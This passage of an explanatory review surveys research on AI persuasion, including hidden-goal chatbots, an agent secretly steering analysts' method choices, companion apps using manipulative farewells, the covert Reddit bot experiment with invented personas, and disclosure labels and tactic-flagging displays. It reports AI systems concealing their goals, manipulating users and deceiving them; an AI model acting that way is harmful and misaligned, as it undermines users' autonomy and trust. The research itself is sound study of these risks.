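Many of the other 7,927 people probably scrolled past the advert without reading it, as people do with most adverts, and others may have doubted that the dollar was real, so it would be wrong to conclude that they refused to talk to an AI. The figure shows how hard it is for any stranger, human or chatbot, to start a political conversation online.

Campaigns had a similar experience in the American midterm elections of November 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that chatbots sent voters more than 3 million text messages, and that about 35,000 conversations followed, a little over 1% of the messages sent.

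Chatbots may still be worth using because they cost less. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, but that traditional methods can currently reach more people. A campaign could therefore save money on the few voters who are willing to talk to a chatbot and still have to buy television adverts to reach the rest.

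The need to attract attention limits a chatbot much less when people already use it. Allan Brooks spent about 300 hours with ChatGPT, unpaid. Simon's argument gives good reason to expect little from campaign chatbots, but it is less reassuring about what a popular chatbot could do if its developer or a hidden instruction gave it something to promote.

### Fading effects and competing messages

Hackenburg and colleagues questioned their participants again in September 2026, mostly about ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect reliably. The AI's remaining effect makes it unlikely that people had only been saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Because so little of the effect lasted, a campaign using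 such chatbots would do best to talk to voters in the last days before an election.

In the study of voters, about a third of the effect remained after a month. Belief in debunked conspiracy theories stayed lower for at least two months, so how long the effect lasts evidently depends on the topic. Nobody in these experiments repeated the conversation every few weeks, though repeating it might have kept the effect from fading.

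Outside an experiment, people also hear from the other side. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT for three rounds. Some first read a short warning that the model was biased against their party. The warning reduced the persuasive effect by 28%, and people who had read it argued back more. Because ChatGPT was arguing against a misconception, the warning protected a false belief. Politicians who attack a chatbot as biased could make their supporters harder for it to persuade, whether its claims are true or false.

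A warning that removes 28% of a chatbot's persuasive effect still leaves most of it, and a rival chatbot could remove more. If each party's chatbot moves a voter 10 points toward its side, a voter who talks to both may end up roughly where she started, though better informed or more confused.

### The missing evidence of persuasion

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive in real life as it is in experiments, we would have seen the results by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the midterms. About 90% of the money supported Republicans, who lost badly. The polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas effective Republican persuasion late in the campaign should have made the polls overestimate them.

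One of the texting campaigns reported that 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied to its chatbot. Tadepalli also points to covert foreign campaigns. OpenAI's first report on such campaigns described five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Some of their operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because hardly anybody else was replying.

The adverts are weak evidence about chatbots, since most were videos and viewers could not argue with any of them. Many were absurd. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) describes one that showed Democratic politicians hiding in a Trojan horse. A programmer in Dallas told the reporter he remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake" but could not recall any details of what he had seen. A viewer like him may feel that someone is trying to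 manipulate him, yet not change his mind.

The election result can't settle the question about chatbots either. If a tenth of the 35,000 people who talked to the campaign chatbots had changed their vote, as in the Canadian and Polish experiments, that would be 3,500 votes in a country where roughly 100 million people vote in a midterm. That would be a large effect per conversation, but too small to notice in the national result. A party that lost badly might also have lost by more without its adverts.

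Tadepalli's evidence is much better suited to showing that AI persuasion has not transformed politics. That could be true even if the experiments are right about what happens in a conversation. His own explanation allows for both, since he thinks the experiments test persuasion in "easy mode", with willing participants who read long messages and trust their source.

Influence may also have occurred where nobody measured it. In CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, the political scientist Chong Ja Ian says that some attempts to influence the midterms may not have come to light, and that their targets have a reason to keep quiet. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Jacob Teeny, a psychologist at Northwestern University, gives the more ordinary example of a chatbot that is asked about dinner and mentions that the dish is Kamala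 Harris's favourite. Organisations that track political adverts would not record this. If the chatbot did it to everyone, researchers would also have no unaffected users to compare with.

This is a fair reply to an argument from missing evidence, but it doesn't show that hidden influence is large. Kalla (2026) measured that influence in November 2026, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to chatbots that they used for eight weeks. One chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The others were ordinary chatbots, but some of their users had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

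The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

His experiment is the strongest evidence so far of a gap between the laboratory and ordinary life, because it measured both in the same study. But the hidden chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, and most people probably don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. The effect may therefore be small because the chatbot rarely had a chance to persuade, even if it was persuasive when it did. It would have many more chances with someone who asks it about her marriage every night.

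## Influence that people did not notice: analysts and moral judgments

An AI agent is a language model that can also act, for example by writing and running code. An agent that helps someone with her job has far more chances to influence her than the hidden chatbot in Kalla's experiment had, because she keeps having to settle questions with its help. She also has little reason to think of its answers as persuasion.

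Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) says people usually assume that experts who use an agent still make the decisions that matter. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption on 50 analysts who specialise in causal inference, or working out from data whether one thing causes another. The analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, estimating how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative and then recommending whether to expand or end it.

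### Yield per hectare or yield per dollar

Each analyst had to make four decisions about method, each between two defensible options. They had to decide whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of operating cost, how to make the statistical comparison, whether to assess all the cooperative's farms or only the enrolled ones, and whether to give large producers more weight. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's diagram of these decisions.

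Suppose that farms in the programme harvest 6 tonnes per hectare and spend $1,200 per hectare, while similar farms outside it harvest 5 tonnes and spend $900. Measured by land, the programme raised productivity by 20%. Measured by money, it lowered productivity by 10%:

Inside the programme: 6 / 1.2 = 5.0 tonnes per $1,000

Outside the programme: 5 / 0.9 ≈ 5.6 tonnes per $1,000

Land is the better measure if the farmers can't get more of it, and money is better if they are short of cash. An agent that favoured land could honestly point out that the cooperative has a limited number of fields, and one that favoured money could just as honestly say that anyone can grow more by buying more fertiliser.

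The agent's system prompt instructed it to favour one option, chosen by a coin flip for each analyst and each decision. The analysts didn't know this. The prompt also instructed the agent not to misrepresent the data and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of these decisions. Without the agent's influence, they would have matched the coin about 50% of the time. The researchers also express the effect as 72 percentage points, which is the difference between the average share of analysts who chose an option when the agent favoured it (86%) and when it favoured the alternative (14%).

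When analysts stated a preference before the agent gave its own, they switched in 60% of cases if the agent then disagreed with them and in 6% if it agreed, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. The 6% indicates how often analysts would have changed their minds anyway. Both percentages come from a small number of decisions. The agent gave its preference first in 77% of the 200 decisions, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). That leaves about 46, and the agent would have disagreed with the analyst in roughly half of them. Still, the gap is far too large to be plausibly due to chance.

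The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and in 39% of decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, an effect Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, in which the first figure mentioned tends to pull later estimates toward it. In many cases the analysts probably had no opinion yet for the agent to change.

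If anchoring is the right comparison, a confident colleague who spoke first might have had a similar effect. No group in the trial worked with a human adviser, so the trial doesn't show that AI is unusually influential.

### Whose decision it was

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated an argument that the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. In the final questionnaire, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Nobody suspected that someone had assigned the agent its position, and analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

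The 15% is weaker evidence than it seems that analysts didn't notice Claude's influence. An analyst asked why she measured yield per hectare will naturally give a reason, such as the shortage of land, rather than explain how she came to think of it. Similarly, most people who explain why the earth goes round the sun don't mention their teacher. An analyst could know that an argument came from Claude and not mention it because nobody had asked.

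The sense of owning a decision is also ambiguous. An analyst who says "This recommendation is mine" can mean that she had the idea, that she agrees with it or that she will take the blame if it is wrong. If she adopted all the agent's suggestions, she could still sincerely mean it in the last two senses. Only 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own.

Herdağdelen and colleagues write that the analysts let the agent settle most of the analysis "whether they were persuaded or went along". An analyst who is persuaded has changed her mind, while one who goes along may have no view and just want to finish the task. The choices and their effect on the farmers are the same in both cases.

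The answers do show that readers of the analysts' explanations would have had little idea how much the agent contributed. Turner, a data scientist, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Managers who treat an expert's signature as proof of independent judgment can miss that influence too.

### Why the final recommendation moved less

The researchers also randomised which final recommendation the agent favoured. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. In the main analysis, the effect was 17 percentage points and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that a simpler analysis, which ignored differences between the participants, gave p = 0.037. Both tests were one-sided, meaning they looked only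 for an effect in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double both p-values.

The trial was too small to measure an effect of this size. With about 25 analysts in each group, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 25 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 25) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points. A gap of 17 or 18 could therefore be luck, but so could its failure to be larger.

According to the researchers, the effect was smaller because the recommendation depended more closely on the numbers. The cooperative had set a threshold for how effective the programme should be, so an analyst whose estimate fell well below it had a clear reason to recommend ending the programme, whatever the agent said. The choice between hectares and dollars had no such threshold.

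But the agent had already influenced the numbers. Four choices between two options allow 2⁴ = 16 analyses, some of which will put the programme above the threshold and others below it. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Herdağdelen and colleagues tried to predict from the four coin flips alone whether each analyst would recommend expanding or ending the programme. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The exact figure deserves little weight because there were only about three analysts for each of the 16 combinations. The mechanism is still believable, because the choice of how to measure a programme can strongly affect whether it appears to have worked.

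The agent might also have led analysts to make recommendations that contradicted their own estimates. The estimated effect was 23 percentage points, but it was too uncertain to rule out chance (p = 0.110).

### How far the trial applies

The analysts did a single task with invented data. They knew the methods but not farming, and someone who had studied crop yields for twenty years would probably have firmer opinions about hectares. Almost a third had worked as analysts for two years or less.

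The researchers registered their plan for analysing the data only after 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from seeing the results and then choosing the analysis that looks best. The late registration hardly matters for the 72-point effect, which would appear in almost any reasonable analysis. It matters more for the final recommendation, where one analysis gives a p-value below the usual cutoff of 0.05 and another gives one above it.

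Anthropic was also studying its own product, Claude Code. The main result is unlikely to help sell it, so the company had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the finding. A replication by outside researchers using another company's agent would still be valuable, because agents differ in how forcefully they argue.

The researchers acknowledge in The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* that they deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences. An ordinary agent may argue less firmly and so persuade fewer people, but it isn't neutral. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

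In the trial, coin flips decided which way the agents pushed each analyst, so different analysts were pushed in different directions. Agents that share a preference could do a different kind of damage. If fifty analysts in fifty ministries use the same agent, it will push nearly all of them the same way, and a reader who sees them agree may count fifty independent opinions when the agreement came from the agent.

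The agent may well have been useful too. Analysts who used it finished in a median of 65 minutes, and three of the 50 made serious methodological errors. Another 11 analysts who chose to work without it took 90 minutes, and six of them made serious errors. This group was less experienced on average, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to the agent. But an analyst who gave up the agent to protect her independence might make more mistakes.

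None of the four decisions had a wrong answer, so the trial doesn't show whether analysts would follow the agent's advice when it was wrong. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro that tested this. They gave 3,132 people difficult questions with deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI, and always allowed them to answer "I don't know". People gave that answer much less often when they had the suggestions. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying people for correct answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly. The experiments used general questions rather than professional work, but they suggest that people can follow an AI's advice even when it is wrong.

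One suggested remedy is for analysts to write down their preference before they consult the agent. The trial gives this limited support. Analysts who had already stated the opposite view still sided with the agent in 60% of cases, well below 86% but still a majority. Those who stated a view first may also have known more about the question. Asking the agent to make the best case for each option addresses the problem more directly, because the trial's agent influenced people mostly by leaving one case out.

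### Judging other people's behaviour

Moral judgments should be harder to change than a choice between two statistical methods, because people care about them and held them before the conversation began. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 53 young adults (average age 23) recruited at the University of Hong Kong.

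Each participant considered eight events, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. They rated from 1 to 9 how immoral each event was and how much punishment it deserved. After each pair of ratings they talked with a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud while it replied in text, and then rated the event again. For four events, the chatbot discussed the event and tried to change the rating. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

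The system prompt described the persuasive chatbot as an ethics coach with a "neutral position" and included instructions not to reveal which way it was steering. If the participant had rated an event above 5, the chatbot raised mitigating considerations, such as the pressure the person was under. If the rating was below 5, it raised aggravating ones, such as harm the person should have foreseen. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random.

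| Conversation | First rating | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arguing for leniency (47 people)** | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| **Arguing for strictness (26 people)** | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| **Unrelated subject (47 people)** | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The scale has eight steps, so on a 100-point scale the immediate shifts would be about 6 points toward leniency and about 16 toward strictness. Both are plausible for a five-minute conversation.

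People's judgments may also have shifted because they reflected on the event, not because the chatbot persuaded them. The chatbot nearly always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, and five minutes of thinking about a nepotistic manager might moderate an extreme judgment even if the chatbot had no agenda. In the comparison conversations, nobody discussed the event. The researchers could have separated persuasion from reflection by randomly choosing which way the chatbot pushed for every event, as Herdağdelen's team did, or by adding a chatbot that discussed the event without taking a side.

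Extreme ratings also tend to move toward the middle by chance when people rate the same thing again. Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the comparison events into those with high and low first ratings. Neither group changed significantly within the session, so chance doesn't explain the immediate effect. Two weeks later, the ratings of the high comparison events had fallen, while those of the events for which the chatbot had argued for leniency had stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the fall narrowed the gap between the persuaded and unpersuaded judgments, so the table overstates how much of the change still came from the chatbot.

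Their claim that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks is even weaker, because the later ratings did not differ significantly from those given right after the conversation in their own tests.

The title's reference to moral values also overstates the findings. The researchers chose events that people in an earlier test had found moderately immoral, so that judgments could move in either direction. Someone who becomes more forgiving of a nepotistic manager may hold the same values and simply think that the manager had a better excuse. The desire to punish changed much less, with a modest overall effect straight after the conversation and no detectable effect two weeks later.

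Participants also rated how much they liked each chatbot and how convincing they found it. The persuasive chatbot and the one that chatted about pets got similar ratings on both questions, with no statistically significant differences. Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the influence. But participants could have noticed that the chatbot was steering them and liked it anyway, and a "convincing" rating is hard to interpret for a chatbot that talks about pets. The researchers would have learned more by asking participants directly whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds. The ratings do suggest that, as in the conspiracy experiments, people's general impression of the chatbot did not alert them to its influence.

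### Gloomy chatbots and manipulative ones

A poor impression of a chatbot doesn't necessarily protect people from its influence either. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people each talk about a charity with one of eight chatbots. The chatbots covered every combination of optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational.

Genç and colleagues had predicted that optimistic chatbots would raise more money. People who talked with a pessimistic one felt worse and less attached to the cause, and rated the chatbot less trustworthy and less competent, yet they tended to donate more. The researchers suspect that gloomy language puts people in a bad mood that makes them more willing to comply. Perhaps some people donated to feel better.

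The evidence that pessimistic chatbots increased donations is weak. The chatbot's overall personality had no significant effect on what people decided, and an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers had found that optimism drew more donations. People who trusted the chatbot more were also more likely to give, so distrust probably did not increase donations. The cautious reading is that people thought less of the pessimistic chatbots but did not donate less after talking to them.

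If impressions are an unreliable guide to manipulation, one might look for it in the wording instead. Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested this in experiments with Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health. In one version, the system prompt told Gemini to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. In another, it gave Gemini the same hidden goal but did not ask for manipulation and told it not to deceive.

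In the conversations about policy, 30.3% of replies contained at least one such tactic when the prompt asked for them and 8.8% when it didn't. Both versions changed more opinions than the information cards that the control group read, but there was no significant difference between the two versions in how many opinions they changed. In finance, however, the manipulative version was better at strengthening beliefs that people already leaned toward, and in health it was better at getting people to change sides.

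People were less likely to move in Gemini's direction when a conversation contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it disparaged some group or made them doubt their surroundings. These correlations don't show that guilt backfires, because Gemini may have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. The researchers did not randomly assign individual tactics, and they describe the correlations as exploratory.

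This result helps explain how Herdağdelen's agent could be so influential while remaining polite and accurate. Guilt and threats are the easiest parts of manipulation to recognise, and a chatbot with a hidden goal can often influence people without them.

### Whether this is manipulation

Suppose an analyst hears a sound argument for measuring yield per hectare, adopts it and forgets that it came from the agent. One can argue that nobody manipulated her, because the argument was honest, she had the training to assess it, and she could have asked for the other side at any time. TecnoAndroid makes this case, noting that following a convincing and methodologically sensible argument does not in itself mean giving up one's intellectual autonomy. People forget the source of most of what they know, and forgetting who gave a good reason does not make the reason any worse.

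The same analysts would have accepted the opposite argument, but this is weak evidence that they were manipulated. The researchers chose decisions with two defensible options, and a sensible person who finds both about equally good may let almost anything decide between them. Similarly, we don't call a waiter manipulative because most of the table orders the fish he recommends.

The opposite answer starts from the fact that the agent concealed how its preference was chosen. A coin toss had decided it, but it looked like the judgment of a well-informed adviser. A good adviser's preference is some evidence for an option, but a coin toss is not, because it is just as likely to pick the worse option. An analyst who gave any weight to the agent's preference for hectares was relying on evidence that did not exist. She could still give weight to its arguments, but had she known that it was looking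 for arguments on one side only, she would have read them differently, the way people listen to a barrister when they know who is paying her.

By Akbulut and colleagues' definition, rational persuasion requires transparent goals as well as good evidence. The agent in the trial and the supposedly neutral ethics coach both offered good evidence, but neither was transparent about its goals, and the coach had instructions to hide which way it was steering people. Both conversations were therefore at least partly manipulative, even though a fact-checker might have found nothing wrong with them. The waiter's recommendation would also seem manipulative if the restaurant had secretly told him to sell the fish before it went off.

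An ordinary agent that habitually prefers hectares is a harder case, because nobody has given it a goal to hide. Its one-sided advice can still mislead an analyst who assumes that there is little to say for the alternative because the agent doesn't mention it. But she can usually get the missing arguments by asking the agent for them, which makes it more like a biased textbook than a swindler.

Researchers could test how much the concealment mattered by telling half the analysts about the coin before they submitted their work, and letting everyone revise it. If the informed analysts kept their choices as often as the others, the arguments had probably persuaded them on their merits, although some would no doubt keep a choice only because they had already spent an hour on it. If many reversed their choices, they had been trusting the agent's judgment more than its reasons.

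## When people notice or are told: farewells, the Reddit experiment and disclosure

The analysts had little chance of noticing that their agent was steering them, because its advice never conflicted with anything they had said they wanted. Steering is easier to notice in companion apps, which sell conversations with an artificial friend or partner. When a user says goodbye, a reply designed to keep her talking openly conflicts with what she has just said she wants.

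### Saying goodbye to a companion

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times with each app and classified the replies.

In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies contained at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness companion from a public benefit corporation. None of its replies was manipulative, which shows that a companion can let people leave. The other five companies earn more when users stay longer, but this doesn't prove that they designed the replies to keep users there. Chai carries adverts but had the lowest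 rate of the five. On some apps the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character written as a possessive boyfriend may cling to the user because that is his role.

Many users never say goodbye to a chatbot. In three sets of real chats, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations included a goodbye, though the share rose above half among some of the longest conversations. The tactics therefore mostly reach the most engaged users.

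De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 Americans chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Extra time | Extra messages | Hostile or uneasy responses |
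|---|---|---|---|
| **Polite farewell** | 16 seconds | 0.2 | not analysed |
| **Curiosity: "I want to say one more thing"** | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 4.1% |
| **Restraint: grabs the user's arm** | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 32.6% |
| **Pressure: "You're just going to leave?"** | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 10.9% |
| **Surprise: "You're leaving already?"** | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 6.4% |
| **Neediness: "I exist solely for you, remember?"** | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 20.8% |

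The last column covers about 50 people per tactic, all of whom wrote at least one more message, so it misses anyone who left in disgust without replying.

The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, apparently refers to the number of messages. The most effective tactic kept people about six times as long as a polite farewell did, or 82 seconds longer. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may have been happy to stay. People who needed to leave would probably be harder to delay.

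People stayed longest after the curiosity message, and it annoyed them least. Everyone who replied to it in the analysed conversations showed curiosity, often by asking what Jessie wanted to say. After the other tactics, some of the extra messages came from people who were angry and stayed to tell the chatbot off. Across all the tactics, three quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. One person answered Jessie's pleas with "You have been more than enough."

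Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. Guilt may matter more in a long relationship than after 15 minutes with a stranger. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas had earlier found that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion.

In a final experiment, the tactics made people more likely to feel manipulated, to want to quit the app and to speak badly of it. These effects were strongest for needy or coercive messages. A company that measured only how long people stayed might therefore keep using messages that drive customers away. But it could also learn to appeal to curiosity, which few people seem to resent. A user who relied on irritation as a warning would notice coercive messages but miss appeals to curiosity, the tactic that worked best.

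### When users sense an agenda

Users can also sense an agenda in the middle of a conversation. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion chatbot called Day and had 22 adults talk with it for a month. Day had a goal for each conversation, which participants did not know at first. They spent about 75 hours with it in total, over some 192 sessions.

Day seemed to some participants to have intentions, and one said, "It has a mind of its own." Some felt "pushed" when it kept returning to one subject and asked for more about their feelings. They also thought it was deliberately taking over when it said that it was bored and wanted to talk about something else.

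In both cases people noticed how Day ran the conversation, which is different from noticing what belief it was promoting. A chatbot that slanted its answers but let the user choose every subject would show neither habit. The software engineer's Charlotte showed the first habit, since her replies kept returning to her freedom, but he took this persistence for sincerity. Persistence can therefore be a sign that a chatbot is steering the conversation and still not make the user suspicious.

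At the end, the researchers showed participants Day's instructions and the profiles it had built of them. Some felt empowered, while others were disenchanted. The study describes participants' impressions and doesn't measure influence, and asking people who was in control may prompt them to remember a struggle. Still, it suggests that the same disclosure can reassure one user and spoil the experience for another.

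### The Reddit experiment

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The forum has 3.8 million members, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). On 26 April 2025, the forum's moderators announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly been posting AI-written comments there for months.

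The bots made more than a thousand comments and invented identities that included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. A separate program scanned users' profiles for personal details that could make the comments more persuasive, as Vice's *AI chatbots secretly ran a mind control experiment on Reddit* describes. (In larger experiments, such tailoring has added little.)

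The researchers reportedly claimed in their draft that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, and PC Gamer put that figure in the headline of *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. The researchers then decided not to publish, so no journal will review the claim.

There are other reasons to doubt it. On a live forum, the bots are compared with whoever happens to comment, including people who type one sarcastic line and leave. When Hackenburg's team compared AI with debaters who had prepared for hours, the AI's effect was only about 55% larger. A ratio can also make rare successes sound common. If 2% of human comments and 8% of AI comments changed someone's mind, the AI would be four times as persuasive but would still fail 92% of the time.

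Reddit's spam filters may also have distorted the sample. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* notes that the filters hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts the researchers had created. That leaves 13, the number given in Heise's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*. If the figures describe only those 13, they cover the accounts the filters were least likely to detect as bots. People who post on this forum have also asked to have their minds changed, so success there is weak evidence about persuading people who haven't.

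The outrage came after the announcement on 26 April. Some members may have suspected individual comments earlier, but they had generally read them as the work of other people. Now they learned who had written the comments and why, and for many that was enough to make an ordinary argument feel like manipulation, even though the words were the same. In a statement quoted by The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*, the moderators called the project "psychological manipulation".

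A Reddit member who read a bot's comment and rejected it could still be angry about being deceived and studied without knowing it. The anger is therefore good evidence that the researchers wronged people, but it doesn't show how many of them the bots persuaded.

Members whom the bots did persuade had a further reason to be angry. Someone who gave weight to the trauma counsellor's experience was relying on invented experience, so she should now be less confident in her new opinion. If a bot had instead persuaded her with a published statistic, she could look it up, and it would matter much less that a program had cited it.

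eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* quotes an email in which the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports the moderators' reply that OpenAI had studied persuasion with data from the forum "without experimenting on non-consenting human subjects". Researchers using old posts can't observe whether an AI comment changes the mind of someone who wrote in 2019. But researchers have since tested thousands of people who agreed to take part, and Kalla even tested hidden persuasion over eight weeks.

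The university had warned the principal investigator but at first stood by its approval of the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). It then told reporters that it would investigate and review how it assesses such projects. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, writing for a coalition of independent technology researchers, called the experiment unquestionably unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025).

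### An AI label and a statement of intent

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. Chatbot users may already know this, but such a notice would have been news to people on r/changemyview, who didn't know they were arguing with an AI.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this on 1,500 British adults in the last week of July. Each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for the policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot's instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no label. A second saw a card with the EU's "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner during it. For a third group, the card also quoted the chatbot's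 instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 points with the AI label, and only 6.3 points with the statement of intent. The researchers could rule out an effect of the AI label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The statement of intent appeared to reduce persuasion on all 60 policies.

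The label failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. They did notice it, and 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. But in every group, 98% to 99% of participants said they had talked to an AI, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered one. It was harder to guess that the chatbot had a position to defend and instructions to hide it. Once people knew this, they had a reason to ask what the chatbot was leaving out, and they reported arguing back more in their own minds.

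The statement revealed the goal, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The concealment may have caused much of the effect, because learning that an adviser has orders to hide something is a reason to distrust him. A campaign that openly announced its goal might lose less of its influence.

There was also no group without a persuasive conversation, so the three figures are before-and-after changes. If support would have risen by 2 points anyway, the statement reduced the chatbot's own effect from 11.1 points to 4.3, or by

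(11.1 − 4.3) / 11.1 ≈ 61%

rather than the 52% that the raw figures imply. The gap of nearly 7 points between the groups is secure in either case.

People who read the statement rated the conversation 0.6 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale, although the chatbot persuaded them only half as much. The AI label had no detectable effect on this rating. Those who read the statement also rated the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it.

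Their anger was low, however, averaging below 2 out of 7 in every group, in sharp contrast to the reaction on Reddit. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, and those who were told the chatbot's purpose learned it before the conversation, when they could still use the information. The members of r/changemyview found out afterwards, when they could only reconsider opinions they had already formed.

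Disclosure also depends on honesty. Companies or campaigns that want to deceive people can misstate their purpose or omit it, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want statements of purpose to be binding and open to audit. Even an honest company could not disclose a preference that it didn't know its model had picked up in training.

### A display that points out the tactics

Someone else could instead watch the chatbot for signs of manipulation. Smith and colleagues built the display that reduced the shift toward a harmful view from 15.3 points to 3.3. After the third reply, a notice warns the user that the chatbot may be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each suspect reply shows the kind of pressure it uses (emotional, cognitive or social). Clicking the reply highlights the relevant phrase and brings up an explanation of the tactic and the hidden goal it may serve.

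The researchers first tried the display on 12 people. One said the tags made clear something they had only half noticed, "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". Hardly anyone used a side panel that listed every tactic in detail, so the researchers replaced it with a short summary.

Most people who used the final display did not confront the chatbot. Of the 1,927 messages they wrote, 40.5% contained no resistance, 28.4% disputed what the chatbot had said and only 4.6% challenged its motives. People who resisted less tended to move further toward the harmful view, though the correlation was modest (0.28). Resisting may have protected people, or those who already disagreed may have had more to argue about. People who more often challenged the chatbot's motives were not reliably less likely to move in its direction.

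The display had its largest effects on how ethical and well-intentioned people thought the chatbot was. Its effect on their intention to follow the chatbot's advice was about 40% smaller. People sometimes use advice from an adviser they distrust, especially when they have no other advice.

The main obstacle to using such a display outside the laboratory is that it would have to infer the chatbot's tactics from the text. In the experiment, the chatbot planned its tactics before writing each reply, and the display took them from that plan. When Smith's team tried using a language model to infer tactics from text, its results barely matched those of human readers.

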